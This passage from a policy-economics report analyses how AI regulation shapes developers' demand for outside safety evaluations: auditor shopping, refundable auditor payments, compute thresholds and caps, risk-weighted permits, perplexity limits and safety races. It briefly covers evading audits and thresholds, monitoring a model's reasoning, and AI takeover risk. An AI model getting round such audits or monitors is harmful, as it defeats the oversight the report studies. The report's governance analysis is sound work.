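| Strict evaluation | $1.5m | $201.5m | $191.5m |

If only the strict evaluation were available, the developer would pay over 100 times as much for it as it would have before the legal requirement. But the 5% risk has an expected cost of $10 million (0.05 × $200 million), while the faults that the test finds are worth only $4 million to the developer, so it would pay $9.3 million more for the sham. The requirement has increased demand for certificates, but the developer, which used to slightly prefer the strict evaluation, now strongly prefers the sham.

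The 5% risk is an assumption. Real faults can account for only 1 percentage point of it, because 2% of models have one and the test finds half of those. The rest would have to come from false alarms, disputes over method, or tests that run past the launch date. But even a much smaller risk would change the developer's choice, because without the duty the strict evaluation was worth only $0.7 million more to the developer than the sham. The developer prefers the sham once the added risk of losing the launch exceeds 0.35%.

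The outcome improves if the developer can fix a problem and retake the test. A 5% chance of a four-week delay, at about $1 million a week, has an expected cost of $0.2 million, which leaves the strict evaluation ahead by $0.5 million. But retakes need limits. If a developer could take a faulty model to three evaluators, each with an independent 50% chance of missing the fault, and show the regulator only the best result, it would get its certificate 87.5% of the time. Requiring developers to register each evaluation before it begins and disclose every result would make this harder.

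These numbers illustrate auditor shopping, in which a company looks for the evaluator most likely to pass it. Developers have little motive to do this under the Illinois law, where a strict auditor might expose them to a fine and some embarrassment but couldn't block a launch. The motive would be much stronger under Amodei's outline. Common Dreams reports a related objection to the outline from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They doubt that anyone can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and they fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

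### How should a government pay auditors it can't judge?

A government might try to counter the demand for easy tests by rewarding good auditors itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants to do this but can't tell good auditors from poor ones.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, an auditor that invests catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one that doesn't never catches any. Investing costs one unit more than the extra income it brings, so without government money every auditor prefers not to invest.

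The companies then see how good their auditor is and decide how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a good auditor. They compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast and is more likely to win, but it runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. When the prize is large and unsafe companies have this speed advantage, the model's equations imply that society is better off with safe companies once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, but unaudited companies learn to be safe only above about 78%. Auditing can do the most good between those two figures, a range Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone.

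The government can pay auditors in one of two ways. With "adversarial incentives" it pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught. With "vigilant incentives" it pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past. For a payment of 1.2 units, the auditors' profits are:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Refundable payment, good auditor | Refundable payment, poor auditor |
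|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty doesn't sustain good auditing, even though paying only for results seems efficient for the government. Companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. It loses one unit and stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still collects nothing from companies that behave safely.

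A refundable payment rewards the auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour. In the bottom row a good auditor makes 0.2 units, since its companies behave safely and it keeps the money. A poor auditor loses the payment because its companies are unsafe and it misses them. If *g* is the payment, *k* the extra cost of being good and *q* the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company, auditors choose to be good when

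*g* > *k* / (1 − *q*²)

The square appears because an auditor keeps the money only if it catches both of the competing companies. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0, the government must pay just over 1 unit. If poor auditors caught half of all unsafe companies, the government would have to pay more than 1.33 units.

Even in the model, the remedy only partly works. Once companies are reliably safe, a poor auditor keeps the whole payment and saves the cost of auditing well (top row), so some auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour returns for a time. A regulator that tested companies itself, with the same detection rate, would eliminate unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it would also slow companies down when the risk is low enough that society would rather they moved fast. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors when the risk is uncertain, although these auditors still depend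 on a government that can find out what they missed.

That dependence is a serious problem for rare faults. In the model, every company a poor auditor reviews is unsafe, and the government always finds out. In the base case, by contrast, only 2% of AI models have a serious fault. Even if every missed fault came to light, a sham evaluator would keep a refundable payment 98% of the time and a real one 99% of the time. If the real evaluation cost $1 million more, the payment would have to exceed $100 million to make it worthwhile. Refundable payments are more promising for deliberate neglect of safety, which many companies might attempt and which leaves a trail of documents, than for accidental faults that only a good test would reveal.

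The frontier AI industry also has far fewer than 50 companies. Bova and colleagues found that cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of companies to 10 weakened the benefits. The model matches companies with auditors, so it doesn't directly represent auditor shopping. Bova and colleagues predict that AI companies will pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably, but this isn't a result of the model. They also give reasons why the prediction might be wrong. For example, a demanding auditor could bring prestige, or a rival could win customers with a more reliable evaluation.

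### Replies to auditor shopping

The simplest remedy is to forbid paying evaluators based on their results, as Illinois does and as Anthropic's draft would. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator could still lose its next contract over a critical one. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects four more years of work has $8 million to lose by upsetting its client, even though this year's fee is safe. Longer fixed contracts, or requiring developers to change evaluators on a set schedule, would weaken that pressure.

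Accreditation works by excluding the worst evaluators. If the regulator no longer accepts sham evaluations, the developer in the example has to buy the strict one, for which it would still pay up to $191.5 million. The benefit depends on what an evaluator has to prove to be accredited. To register in California, an auditor will have to describe its procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, and the state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. An evaluator could describe its procedures well and still fail to find problems. SB 813's requirement of demonstrated expertise is closer to what is needed, though an accreditor would also have to decide what counts as a good evaluation.

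A regulator could measure rigour directly by giving evaluators models with planted faults. An evaluator's record on ordinary models is nearly useless for this because faults are so rare. If the regulator planted ten faults, a sham evaluator would find none, while an evaluator that normally finds half of them would have only about a 0.1% chance of missing them all. The regulator would have to keep the planted faults secret and make them resemble real ones, which may be difficult for the most dangerous capabilities.

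A regulator could also assign the evaluator, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The evaluator would then no longer have to please the developer to win its next job. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts provides a legal basis for something similar, but the Commission may use it only occasionally. From 2027, Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the law. A state could add evaluation fees to a charge like this and pay the evaluators itself. However, the regulator would have to recognise good evaluators and resist pressure from the industry to appoint lenient ones.

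Liability would make a careless certificate expensive for the evaluator. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But a small evaluator can't pay for a $400 million loss, and it might avoid frontier models rather than risk its whole business. Requiring evaluators to carry insurance would help if insurers could judge their work. Neither California's register nor the Illinois law makes an auditor pay for the harm that follows a missed fault.

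Liability rules can also make shopping worse. An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise. The developer in the previous section faces $1 billion in liability for a missed fault. Without the presumption, a sham evaluation would save it nothing in expected liability, and a real one would save it $10 million. If the presumption halved what the developer expects to pay, a sham would save it $10 million and a real evaluation $15 million. The certificate would be worth more, but the extra saving from a real evaluation over a sham would fall from $10 million to $5 million. California dropped the presumption before it enacted the bill.

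Embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposes, might also reduce shopping for evaluators. An evaluator that works inside the company all year can see how staff prepare a model for a test and whether they have already tried another evaluator. But working so closely with the developer could make it reluctant to deliver bad news, particularly if the developer can end the arrangement.

### Staying below the threshold

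A developer can avoid a duty altogether by using less compute. The temptation is greatest just above the threshold. In the earlier example of the compute cap, an extra chip-hour was worth 10 − 0.05*c* dollars and cost $2, so the developer chose 160 million chip-hours. Since the last few chip-hours are worth barely more than they cost, giving them up is cheap. If a developer reduces its use by *x* million chip-hours from its preferred amount, it loses

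½ × 0.05 × *x*² million dollars

Cutting 10 million chip-hours costs a developer $2.5 million, and cutting 20 million costs $10 million. If a duty costs $10 million to obey, a developer that wants to exceed the threshold by up to 20 million chip-hours would rather stay below it. A developer that wants to exceed it by 60 million would lose $90 million by cutting back, so it would accept the duty. Threshold avoidance is therefore likely to affect companies close to the threshold much more than the leaders, unless the duty puts a valuable launch at risk.

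The level of the threshold matters too. The first section's 90-day run on 10,000 chips used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a third of the Illinois one. Reaching the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000 of the same chips.

The Illinois law blocks some of the obvious ways to avoid its requirements. A developer has to count the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, so it can't keep a model under the limit by splitting the work into stages. A company that builds on an existing model also has to count the compute used to train that model. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the law by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The definition doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to run one model to produce training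 data for another, and this could become a way to build a capable model under the limit.

The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations without Illinois requiring it to commission an audit. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise business sales, might be such a laboratory. The EU's threshold would cover the company if it offered the model in Europe, since the AI Act has no revenue test.

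The evidence so far comes from the design of the laws, not from developers' behaviour. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, so no developer has yet had to choose between a smaller training run and a mandatory audit there. Even then, a run just below the threshold will be weak evidence that the developer was avoiding an audit, because developers also reduce training compute for unrelated reasons, such as better algorithms or a shortage of chips.

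### What if there aren't enough evaluators?

A legal requirement can increase demand for evaluations much faster than the number of experienced evaluators can grow, and METR already struggles to hire them. A developer with a $200 million launch at stake would pay a high fee to avoid a queue. If delay costs about $1 million a week, skipping a four-week wait is worth $4 million before counting lost sales. The richest developers would get the earliest appointments. Higher fees should eventually attract new evaluators, but training someone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes time, and developers compete for the same people.

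Evaluators could also respond by testing each model less. If the field has enough staff for five full evaluations a year and a new duty requires ten, each model gets half the time. If half the staff time means half the sensitivity *r*, then under the earlier formula the chance of missing a fault rises from 50% to about 71% (the square root of 0.5), and the chance of finding it falls to about 29%. The chance of finding a fault falls by less than half because the first hours of testing are the most productive. Evaluators would therefore find more faults with ten shorter tests than with five full ones if all the models were equally risky. But if they had previously chosen the five riskiest models, with a 4% chance of a fault compared with 1% for the others, the expected number of faults found would fall from 0.10 to 0.07 a year. A threshold that requires the same few evaluators to test every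 large model could therefore make the public less safe than a smaller number of well-chosen tests.

Rules about independence are sensible protections against lenient auditors, but they make the shortage worse in the short run by shrinking the pool of eligible people. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and many people with that expertise have worked for the developers. California will bar auditors from assigning anyone to audit a company where that person had a significant role in the same subject during the previous 12 months.

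Process audits will probably be easier to supply than tests of what a model can do. Under CalMatters' text of AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the state's independence rules, so large accounting firms can enter the market with their existing staff and procedures. Those firms know how to check records and internal controls but have much less experience testing whether a model can break into a computer network. A law that accepts a process audit as sufficient gives a developer no reason to pay for that test as well.

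Governments can directly increase the supply of evaluators. Bova and colleagues suggest paying new auditors to enter the market, partly to prevent large ones from buying up their competitors. A regulator could also introduce the evaluation requirement in stages, starting with the riskiest models, or allow a temporary exemption when no qualified evaluator is free. The EU's code already has such an exemption. It avoids long delays and worthless certificates, but when evaluators are scarce, it lets models reach the public with no external evaluation.

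## What changes when compute is capped?

A compute cap, unlike an evaluation duty, creates demand for outside evaluation only if its designers link the two. All the caps discussed here are proposals, so nobody has observed how developers respond to them. Their likely effects depend on which term of *W* they change: losses avoided (*D*), trust (*S*), legal permission (*A*), compute savings (*O*) or the cost of being tested (*C*).

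| Design | Main effect on *W* | Outside check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on the size of training runs | *D* and *S* tend to shrink with the model | Compute audit |
| Limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities research | No direct reward for evaluation; *D* may rise and *C* may change | Compute audit |
| Tradable permits | *O* rises if a good evaluation reduces the permits a developer needs | Compute audit, plus external evaluation if linked |
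| Limit that lifts when safety conditions are met | *A* rises if a developer's own evaluation can lift the limit | Depends on the condition |

### A cap that takes no account of evaluations

Suppose a fixed limit forces the developer in the base case to make its $500 million training run 20% smaller. A smaller model would probably earn less and do less damage when it failed, so let *D* and *S* also fall by 20%, to $3.2 million and $0.8 million. If the evaluation still takes the same staff time, access and two-week delay, *C* stays at $3.5 million:

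*W* = 3.2 + 0.8 − 3.5 = $0.5 million

A 20% cut in compute has reduced the developer's willingness to pay, *W*, by two-thirds, from $1.5 million to $500,000. A 30% cut would reduce *W* to zero.

The size of the fall depends on how the cap affects *C*. Most of *C* is the cost of delaying the model, which would be lower for a cheaper model. If that part of *C* also fell by 20%, *W* would be about $0.9 million. A cap on every developer might reduce *C* further, because rivals could not use the delay to release a much larger model.

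Developers might also make up for the lost compute with better methods. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that US restrictions on chip exports had this effect on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched leading models at a fraction of their training cost. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to save compute, so the case doesn't show how much the restrictions contributed. If better methods fully made up for the missing 20%, *D* and *S* would return to their original values and *W* to $1.5 million.

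*W* could also rise, because a developer that can train fewer large models has more to lose if one fails. If a missed fault would cost it $500 million instead of $400 million, *D* would be $5 million and *W* would be $2.3 million, even with *S* at $0.8 million. An unlinked cap therefore may or may not reduce demand for evaluation.

### How would risk-weighted permits work?

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a cap that would reward evaluation directly. A regulator would first use compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs over a given period and require developers to hold permits for the compute they use.

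The number of permits a developer needs for each unit of compute would depend on a risk multiplier. Independent evaluations would inform the multiplier, so a developer that showed strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits. Developers could trade permits, so those that value compute most could buy from the rest. The regulator would audit developers at random, with escalating penalties for cheating. It could also auction permits to pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

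Christoph gives no prices or multipliers, but the base case can illustrate the effect. Suppose the permits for the full-size run are worth $50 million at a multiplier of 1.0, and an unevaluated model has a multiplier of 1.2. Without an evaluation, the developer needs permits worth $60 million. An evaluation that brings the multiplier down to 1.0 saves $10 million, so

*W* = 4 + 1 + 10 − 3.5 = $11.5 million

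If the cap also made the run 20% smaller, the saving would be $8 million and *W* would be $8.5 million, 17 times what the developer would pay under the unlinked cap. The saving is the same if the government gives the permits away, as long as the developer can sell the ones it doesn't need.

The link also increases demand for weak evaluations. If the regulator accepted a sham, the developer would pay up to $10.8 million for it, compared with $0.8 million before. It would still prefer the real evaluation by $0.7 million, as it did without a cap. But suppose a bad result raised the multiplier to 1.4, which would cost the developer $20 million more than a multiplier of 1.0. The developer would then prefer the sham if the real evaluation added more than a 3.5% risk of that result. When a $200 million launch depended on a certificate, the threshold was 0.35%. Developers therefore have less reason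 to shop for a lenient evaluator when the multiplier changes in small steps than when the decision is all-or-nothing.

Developers need permits before they train a model, but evaluators can't fully test the model until it exists. A regulator could charge every developer for a multiplier of 1.2 at the start and refund the difference after a good evaluation. At a 10% annual cost of capital, waiting six months for a $10 million refund would cost the developer about $0.5 million, leaving most of the incentive intact. The regulator could instead base the multiplier on the developer's previous model. This is simpler, but testing the current model would then not reduce the developer's permit costs for the current run.

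The incentive also weakens as more developers earn good results. Suppose the industry as a whole values compute like the developer in the first section, for which an extra chip-hour costs $2 and is worth 10 − 0.05*c* dollars. The regulator issues 100 million permits. If every model's multiplier is 1.2, the permits cover 83 million chip-hours and each permit is worth about $3.19. If every multiplier is 0.8, they cover 125 million chip-hours and the permit price falls to about $2.19. The industry uses 50% more compute, and each developer saves almost a third less by lowering its multiplier. The regulator could prevent this by issuing fewer permits as multipliers fall.

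Permits have to be scarce for this to work. Christoph notes that the European Union initially issued too many carbon permits and their price crashed. If compute permits became worthless, *O* would be zero no matter how well the evaluators worked.

If auditors would catch one violation in five, a developer that failed to buy $50 million of required permits would expect to lose money only if the penalty exceeded $250 million. Enforcing the permit requirement creates demand for compute audits, whereas demand for evaluations comes from the risk multiplier.

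Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm. He also expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, stop developers from splitting up their work to stay below thresholds, and keep the monitoring from becoming government surveillance. He argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, and compares his multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The comparison supports the general idea, but banks have long records of losses on ordinary loans, while evaluators have no similar record of catastrophes caused by AI models.

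### Permits for efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi also propose tradable permits, but to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Their cap would cover inference (running finished models) for consumers. They exclude training because they think capping all AI development would be harsh and would damage research.

Each year a public body would give companies free allowances according to the formula

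allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company uses, and the benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company would need per FLOP. A company that used 10% less power than the benchmark could sell a tenth of its allowances or save them for later. The assistance factor lets the public body give extra allowances to some companies, such as those that use clean energy, and fewer to others.

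Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that trading reduces computation. A company loses *x*^(−*k*) from poor performance when it uses *x* FLOP, where *k* describes how quickly more computation improves the results, and each FLOP costs *a*. The company's best choice is (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If it can also buy or sell the right to use a FLOP at price *b*, its best choice falls to

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

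With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company's compute use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. But the proof treats a company's allowances as fixed. Under the allocation formula, a company that computes more can receive more allowances later, which weakens the incentive to cut back.

Safety evaluations don't affect a company's allowances under this scheme, so *O* in the base case would stay at zero. An efficient company would have allowances to sell even if its model were dangerous, and a careful one might have to buy them because its chips are old. A government could use the assistance factor to reward good evaluations, but that would be a new policy with a different aim.

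Bornstein and Bedi also briefly suggest that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems during a set period. This would do more for rigour because, as with liability, a sham evaluation would give the developer no protection. If a missed fault would cost the developer a $100 million deposit, *D* in the base case would rise by $1 million.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

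The AI Futures Project would limit what developers do with their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) combines these reports with a 15% cap on capabilities research, which covers any work that makes AI more capable, including training models and the experiments and data behind them.

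A company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it used. Staff and AI tools would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, convert different kinds of chip into a common unit, and estimate how much compute was idle. Finally, the company would publish the totals. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. After it cuts capabilities research to about a fifth of its compute, it uses 51% to serve customers and 11% for other research.

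Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by one year. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in its details. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

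These rules would create demand for compute audits. An auditor would have to confirm that a company's jobs match its report and that the report covers all of its compute. Lifland acknowledges that companies might try to evade the basic method. The audit wouldn't require testing the company's models, and a good evaluation wouldn't entitle the company to a larger research share.

The cap could still affect demand for evaluations indirectly. A company that serves more customers may lose more from a fault. If the cost of a missed fault rose by half, to $600 million, *D* in the base case would rise to $6 million and *W* to $3.5 million. Compute auditors would also have access to records that evaluators could use, such as those showing which models staff are running internally. If the company let the auditors share this information, evaluations might take less time to prepare.

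An earlier proposal from the same group gives evaluators a larger role. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work that they publish. The government would adjust these minimums based on how capable AI models had become, and third parties could help measure capability by testing companies' internal models. This testing would create work for evaluators, but if higher scores led to tighter limits, developers would have a reason to prefer tests that underestimated their models.

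### Limits that depend on safety

Lifland distinguishes between unconditional limits, such as a permanent 10% cap on AI research compute, and conditional limits, which apply only in some circumstances. Developers' demand for external evaluation depends heavily on whether a model is restricted before anyone evaluates it.

Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $200 million, and a strict evaluation has a 5% chance of showing that the model is too dangerous to leave unrestricted. If the restriction applies until the model passes, the evaluation gives the developer a 95% chance of avoiding it, so *A* is $190 million and *W* is $191.5 million. If the restriction applies only after someone shows that the model is dangerous, the evaluation adds a 5% chance of triggering it. *A* is then −$10 million and *W* is −$8.5 million, so the developer would refuse even a free evaluation.

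IFP, a US think tank, proposes a limit of the second kind. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would have an incentive to move resources into other work, such as serving customers. A regulator could require evaluations under such a rule, but developers would still hope for a weak test.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce. For example, a company might have to keep its existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) below 1% a month. A company near the limit could continue its research if it made a stronger case that its systems were safe, or switched to safer but less efficient methods. This would raise *A* for each company separately. However, a 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year, and no evaluator can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Lifland and colleagues admit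 that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers across the industry to agree on a limit that none of them would cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI systems. One possible milestone is a successor to the current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

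Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text of *n* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

On OpenAI's internal test, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

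A limit based on perplexity would apply to the model instead of to compute, so a developer couldn't get around it by training more efficiently. A METR employee commenting in a personal capacity in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered perplexity a better basis than compute alone for this reason. But perplexity leaves out most of what developers do after the first stage of training. The blog points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 despite almost three years of progress in reasoning and other skills. Developers also use different data and ways of dividing text into tokens, and Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

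Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the plan also does not specify who would verify the milestone. An outside body might have to check companies' perplexity scores, but it would learn little about a model's safeguards from them. Pachocki also wants shared norms to be in place by the time very capable models are first used, both for evaluating the models and for challenging developers' safety arguments. Those norms could create more demand for external evaluation than the perplexity limit would.

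If the limit is lifted for everyone once the industry reaches a common milestone, each developer has a reason to let others pay for the work needed to reach it. Suppose lifting the limit is worth $200 million to each of five developers, and a $50 million programme to build and test better monitoring would raise the chance of lifting it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain would be $100 million in total but only $20 million for each developer, so none would pay for the programme alone. A good evaluation of one developer's model would add little to *A*, because that developer would still have to wait for the industry to reach the milestone. Shared funding would therefore suit a common milestone better than separate contracts would.

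Evaluation could become more valuable when a limit lifts. Lifland warns that if a policy only delays training runs, developers may keep improving their methods and then make a sudden leap in capability when the runs go ahead. If that leap raised the chance of a serious fault in the next model from 2% to 6%, *D* in the base case would triple to $12 million.

### Does evaluation use up the cap?

Evaluators have to run a model many times to test it, often on chips the developer provides. Most of this work would probably not count toward a cap on training runs, such as Christoph's. It wouldn't count under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme either, because evaluators are not consumers.

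It is less clear whether a cap on capabilities research would cover evaluations. Larsen and Dean place evaluations under "internal inference", along with a company's own coding agents and some of the work of training new models. They would then separate jobs that make AI more capable from those that don't. A test of whether a model will obey a dangerous request would probably fall outside the cap, but a test of its hacking skills might count toward it, because the results could show developers what to improve.

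Counting evaluations against a compute cap makes them more expensive for the developer. Suppose an evaluation takes 200,000 chip-hours, which cost $0.4 million at the market price of $2 each. In the first section's example, the cap added a shadow price of $3, so each chip-hour was worth $5 to the developer in other uses. If the evaluation counted against that cap, its compute would effectively cost $1 million, and *C* would rise by $0.6 million. For the developer with the 20% smaller run, *W* would fall from $0.5 million to −$0.1 million, so it would no longer accept even a free evaluation.

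Regulators could avoid this by exempting external evaluations from the cap. They would need to define evaluation clearly and have a compute auditor check that exempt jobs met the definition. A fixed allowance for each model would limit abuse, but it could also restrict the evaluator's work. Alternatively, a public body could give evaluators their own chips. That would make them more independent, but a developer would have to let its unreleased model run on someone else's machines.

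Publication rules can also conflict with evaluators' need to keep many of their questions secret. Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares leave only 5% of compute after customers and published safety work. A company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions. Without an exception for secret tests, evaluators would have to compete with all of the company's unpublished research for the remaining 5%.

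### What does extra safety work displace?

Safety work takes compute from something else, whether or not it counts against a cap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, without taking too much compute from customers or delaying progress by more than a year. Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research.

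Taking it from research slows the arrival of better models. At full speed, Gan's company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. Research speed depends on the square root of compute, so halving research's share reduces its speed at any given time to 71% of what it would have been. The company's total compute keeps growing, however, which makes up for some of the loss. Completion takes

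12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √2) ≈ 22.1 months

or 4.1 months longer than at full speed. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. The extra time lets safety researchers learn more before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also lengthens the company's exposure to risk at each stage.

Taking compute from customers avoids the delay. Gan allows customers to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. At a constant rate, this would raise the safety share from 5% to about 15% and reduce the customer share to about 35%. Using more of the safety compute early works better because later models benefit from what researchers have learned. In this scenario, this approach reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

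These percentages are conditional on the scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose the starting shares himself. He also assumes that the danger ends once the company reaches its final capability level, which makes finishing sooner look more attractive.

Whether safety compute should come from customers or research depends on what happens after that point. If customers can then use more than 63.5% of the company's compute, Gan finds that it should come from their share, because slowing research would delay a large improvement in their service. Research should contribute too if customers can't use that much, or if research starts with more than about 64% of compute. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour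 taking some compute from research.

Gan's results don't directly support a 15% research cap. When customers can use all the compute freed from research at the end, the best constant allocation he tested keeps research at 50%. Larsen and Dean want a delay partly to give governments time to act, a benefit that Gan's model doesn't include.

The model can't show what a developer would pay for an external evaluation either, because Gan's company has no interests of its own and follows the regulator's allocation, and its safety research is broader than evaluation. But Gan's assumptions about customers suggest how a research cap could affect *C*. In the model, the value to customers of an extra unit of compute is inversely proportional to the square root of their share. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, which would make the next unit worth about 39% less to them.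 If evaluations didn't count against the research cap, a developer could then run them on compute taken from customers and give up less than before.

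## What changes when each unit of compute is taxed?

A compute levy raises the price of compute and lets each developer decide how much to use. Like a cap, it rewards developers for getting an outside evaluation only if its designers make the tax they owe depend on one. A levy might also make AI safer without any evaluation if expensive compute led developers to take fewer risks.

### Does expensive compute make AI safer?

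Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). Two equations describe what it gets:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. If *β* is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double performance. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer also spends more on safety. *θ* can be negative, which would mean that better systems are easier to make safe.

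A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance. Safety is expressed as odds, so *s* = 4 means that a developer has a 4/(1 + 4) = 80% chance of not causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and all of them suffer from it. The chance that nobody causes one, *σ*, is therefore 64% for two developers at 80% each. A developer's expected payoff is

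*u* = *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

The first term is the chance of winning without a disaster, multiplied by a prize worth 1. The second is that developer's expected loss from a disaster, and the third is its compute bill. The sum does not include harm to the public.

Jensen and colleagues' first claim is that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. (Their introduction words the condition the other way round, but the derivation supports this version.) Putting the first equation into the second shows why:

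*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) × *X*ₛ^*α* × *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*)

If a developer multiplies both inputs by *k*, safety changes by a factor of *k*^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the tipping point is *θ* = 1, and a levy makes every developer halve both inputs. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds of safety change by a factor of

0.5^(0.5 − 0.75) ≈ 1.19

which is a rise of 19%. If *θ* is 0.5, the factor is

0.5^(0.5 − 0.25) ≈ 0.84

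which is a fall of 16%. A developer that started with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster would end up at about 83% in the first case and 77% in the second. In the full model, developers also change how they split their compute, which softens the effect without reversing it.

Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, as a hint that cheaper compute could sometimes improve safety. They also acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales than on how performance scales. These results from 2022 chatbots may not apply to AI agents that can break into other companies' computers.

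In the model, charging developers different prices for compute can also be risky. An enormous discount for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest discount can make a disaster more likely if the rivals neglect safety to keep up. When discounts are modest and safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the more productive developer is often better than helping the one that is behind, but helping neither can be better still. Even a discount for the more cautious developer can make a disaster more likely, unless its rival thinks that safety is trivially easy. These results come from numerical tests at many sets of values, not from mathematical proofs.

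The model has no evaluators. Its developers already know how safe each system is likely to be, so they would learn nothing new from a test. They also can't enter or leave the race, although in reality a large tax might drive out a weaker company and reduce the pressure on the rest. They can use compute only for performance and safety, whereas a real developer could respond to a tax by serving fewer customers without changing its research.

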